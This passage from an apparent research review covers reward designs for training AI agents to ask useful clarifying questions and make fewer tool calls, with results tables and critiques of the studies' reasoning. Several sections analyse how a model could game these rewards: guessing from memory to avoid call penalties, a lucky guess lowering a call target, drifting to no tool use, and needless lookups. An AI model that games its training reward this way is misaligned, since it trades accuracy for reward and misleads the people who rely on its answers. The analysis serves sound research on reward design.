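Staying silent leaves the goal's probability unchanged, so the reward is zero. A pointless question can get a negative reward, because irrelevant text can make the goal harder to predict. During training, the average reward rose to about 0.15, which means an exchange made each token of the goal roughly 16% more probable.

If the simulated user revealed the goal after any question, "Can you tell me more?" would earn the same reward as a specific question. The researchers therefore trained with a strict simulated user, which gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

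They trained on 500 online shopping conversations and tested on 115 new shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks, which use tools the clarifier hadn't seen. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Clarifier | Shopping tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's view of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
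| Trained without subtracting the second term | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the full reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The clearest improvement was in the number of questions, which fell by more than two thirds compared with the untrained clarifier. The gain on shopping tasks was about two tasks out of 115. There was little room for a larger gain, because most of the agent's failures had causes other than not knowing what the user wanted. Even when it had the user's full intentions from the start, it solved only 20% of the shopping tasks and 16% of the airline tasks.

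The researchers present the fourth row as evidence that subtracting the second term matters, but by their own formulas it shouldn't. Their method samples several questions for the same conversation and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. The second term is the same for every question in the group, so subtracting it leaves those differences unchanged. Unless the versions with and without the subtraction also scored silence differently, the five-point difference in their average success could be variation between training runs. If so, the smaller gains elsewhere in the table are uncertain too.

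There is better evidence that the trained clarifier helps different agents. It raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, and all five improved. Most of the gain came on the unfamiliar airline tasks (5.4 points, against 1.4 on shopping). For DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent that gained most, an untrained clarifier based on Qwen3-8B helped almost exactly as much, but it asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

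### Combining several tests of a good question

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a separate model to ask questions, using the findings described earlier about which details matter and which ones users can provide. Rewarding this model based on whether the coding agent then fixes the problem would require running the agent, for up to 30 steps, on every set of questions the model tries, and it wouldn't show which question had helped.

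They used four cheaper checks instead, each scored by a language model:

1. Does the report already contain the answer?
2. Are the questions specific to this problem, or could they appear under any report?
3. Can the user answer, judging by the original full report?
4. Do the questions concern the kinds of information that best predicted success?

Each of the four checks produces one score for the whole set of questions, and the reward is the average of those scores. A set that fails one check gets no credit for that check or any later one. The order matters because the user can easily answer a question that the report already answers, so that question would score well on the third check despite being useless.

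In the fourth check, a question about error details has a weight of 0.34 and one about expected behaviour 0.105.

Qwen3 8B first learned from 3,000 examples of good questions and then trained with this reward on 1,000 more problem reports. The next table shows how a coding agent did on 250 test problems with each version's help. Without any questions, the agent solved 22.4%.

| Version | Problems solved | Questions per problem | Share answerable |
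|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| Reward without the answerability check | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| Reward without the relevance check | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |

The rise from 24.2% to 36.8% is large for 250 problems and is good evidence that the reward taught more than the examples did. The reasons for the rise are less clear. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent, because success fell to nearly the no-question level without the third check. But the second and third versions both asked about 0.85 answerable questions per problem, and their success rates differ by 7.6 points. Only 34% of GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable, no better than the second version's, yet its success rate was 29.6%. Something besides answerability must have mattered, perhaps how useful the answers were or chance differences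 between training runs.

Training and test problems came from different software projects, and different models wrote their incomplete reports, so the trained model can't have succeeded just by memorising the training projects. In one test case, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer and GPT-5 nano asked only for information already in the report, while the trained model asked nothing.

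In all three experiments, though, a language model played the user in both training and testing. This is a serious gap because people in Tang and colleagues' planning study left out the correcting fact far more often than an ordinary simulated user did. A model trained on immediate, exact answers has not practiced noticing a vague reply and asking again.

### Rewarding fewer tool calls

The simplest way to discourage needless calls is to reduce the reward for each one. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, do this by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of calls $m$. In one of their two versions, the factor is

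$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where $c$ sets how lenient the reward is. With $c = 4$, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing, so the model can't gain by giving up on a question to save calls.

However, a model can gain by guessing. Suppose it is right 60% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after four searches. Guessing earns 0.60 on average, while searching earns $0.95 \times 0.50 = 0.475$. The model earns more by guessing, even though its guesses are wrong eight times as often as its answers after searching. A larger $c$ would reverse this, but the best value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and training has to use one value for every question.

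In the other version, the model attempts each question several times, and the target is the fewest calls in any correct attempt. The researchers can also lower the target if a later attempt succeeds with fewer calls. A single lucky guess could set the target to zero for a question the model usually needs to look up. This bias is the reverse of the one in Cheng and colleagues' one-failure rule.

Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy, and a rise of up to 215.4% in "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. Like tokens per correctness, this measure can improve while accuracy falls. For example, it triples if a model goes from 80 correct answers with 200 calls to 60 correct answers with 50 calls.

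*AdaTIR* (2026) compares Wang and colleagues' method with one that adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the question, and reports that the older method consistently lost accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. The comparison isn't exact, because the older method was tested with up to three calls per question and the new method with only one. On a set of competition maths problems, the new method made 44.4% fewer calls than a model trained for correctness alone and scored 6.6 percentage points higher. *LightSearcher* (2025) also tries to avoid penalising searches that hard questions need. It penalises only searches beyond the fewest that have previously produced a good answer to the same question.

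Some agents make fewer tool calls even when training doesn't penalize calls. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned at length before acting made fewer calls than agents that acted quickly. The agents that reasoned at length succeeded in over 70% of their calls and did better on the tasks, though this comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning was the cause.

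### Keeping the calls a task needs

At worst, a penalty can lead a model to stop using tools altogether. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional reward for efficiency, and partway through training it drifted towards making no calls at all. Recovery is difficult because this kind of training relies on comparing attempts at the same task, and if no attempt includes a call, the comparison can't show that a call would have helped.

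Researchers examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long research tasks, and judged that 68% of all tool calls could be removed or merged without losing the evidence for the answer. The smaller and larger models made such calls about equally often.

Their own reward, published in November 2026, sets a budget $B$ for each task before training starts. A judge model reduces a known successful solution to its essential steps, counts them, and lists the evidence they produce. The cost of an attempt is

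$$u = \frac{\text{calls}}{B} + (1 - \text{share of the evidence found})$$

with repeated calls counted twice. At the default setting, a correct answer earns $1 + 0.5\tanh(1 - u)$. The table compares this with the earlier formula, again with $c = 4$, for a task with a budget of four calls.

| Attempt | Wang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right by luck, no calls | 1.00 | 1.00 |
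| Right, two calls, all the evidence | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| Right, four calls, all the evidence | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Right, eight calls, all the evidence | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier example, guessing would still earn 0.60 on average, but four searches that found all the evidence would now earn at least 0.95. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer also earns partial credit for any evidence found, though always less than a correct answer. The researchers add the known successful solution to each group of attempts so that every comparison includes some tool use.

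This reward has the opposite weakness. It doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from real knowledge, so a model that knows the answer gets a reward of 1.00 for answering directly and 1.23 for looking it up in two calls. That matters little on these training tasks, whose known solutions all took at least five calls. If the training mix also included questions like "What does GPA stand for?", the reward could teach the model to look up things it already knows.

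The trained models also respond to a low-effort or high-effort tag in the prompt. Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested each on GAIA with both tags, for six results in total. In five, the trained model had a higher success rate than the original model and made fewer calls. In the sixth, it matched the original's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. None of the models stopped calling tools during training.

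They then tested the models on four sets of questions that require combining several facts. The 4B and 27B models kept or improved their success rates with fewer calls, but the 9B model lost accuracy with both tags. Three of the four sets come from collections that also supplied some of the pool of training tasks, so the models may have trained on similar types of questions, though not on the test questions themselves. The models also had the same four tools in training and testing, so the results don't show whether they would still make the calls they need with an unfamiliar tool.
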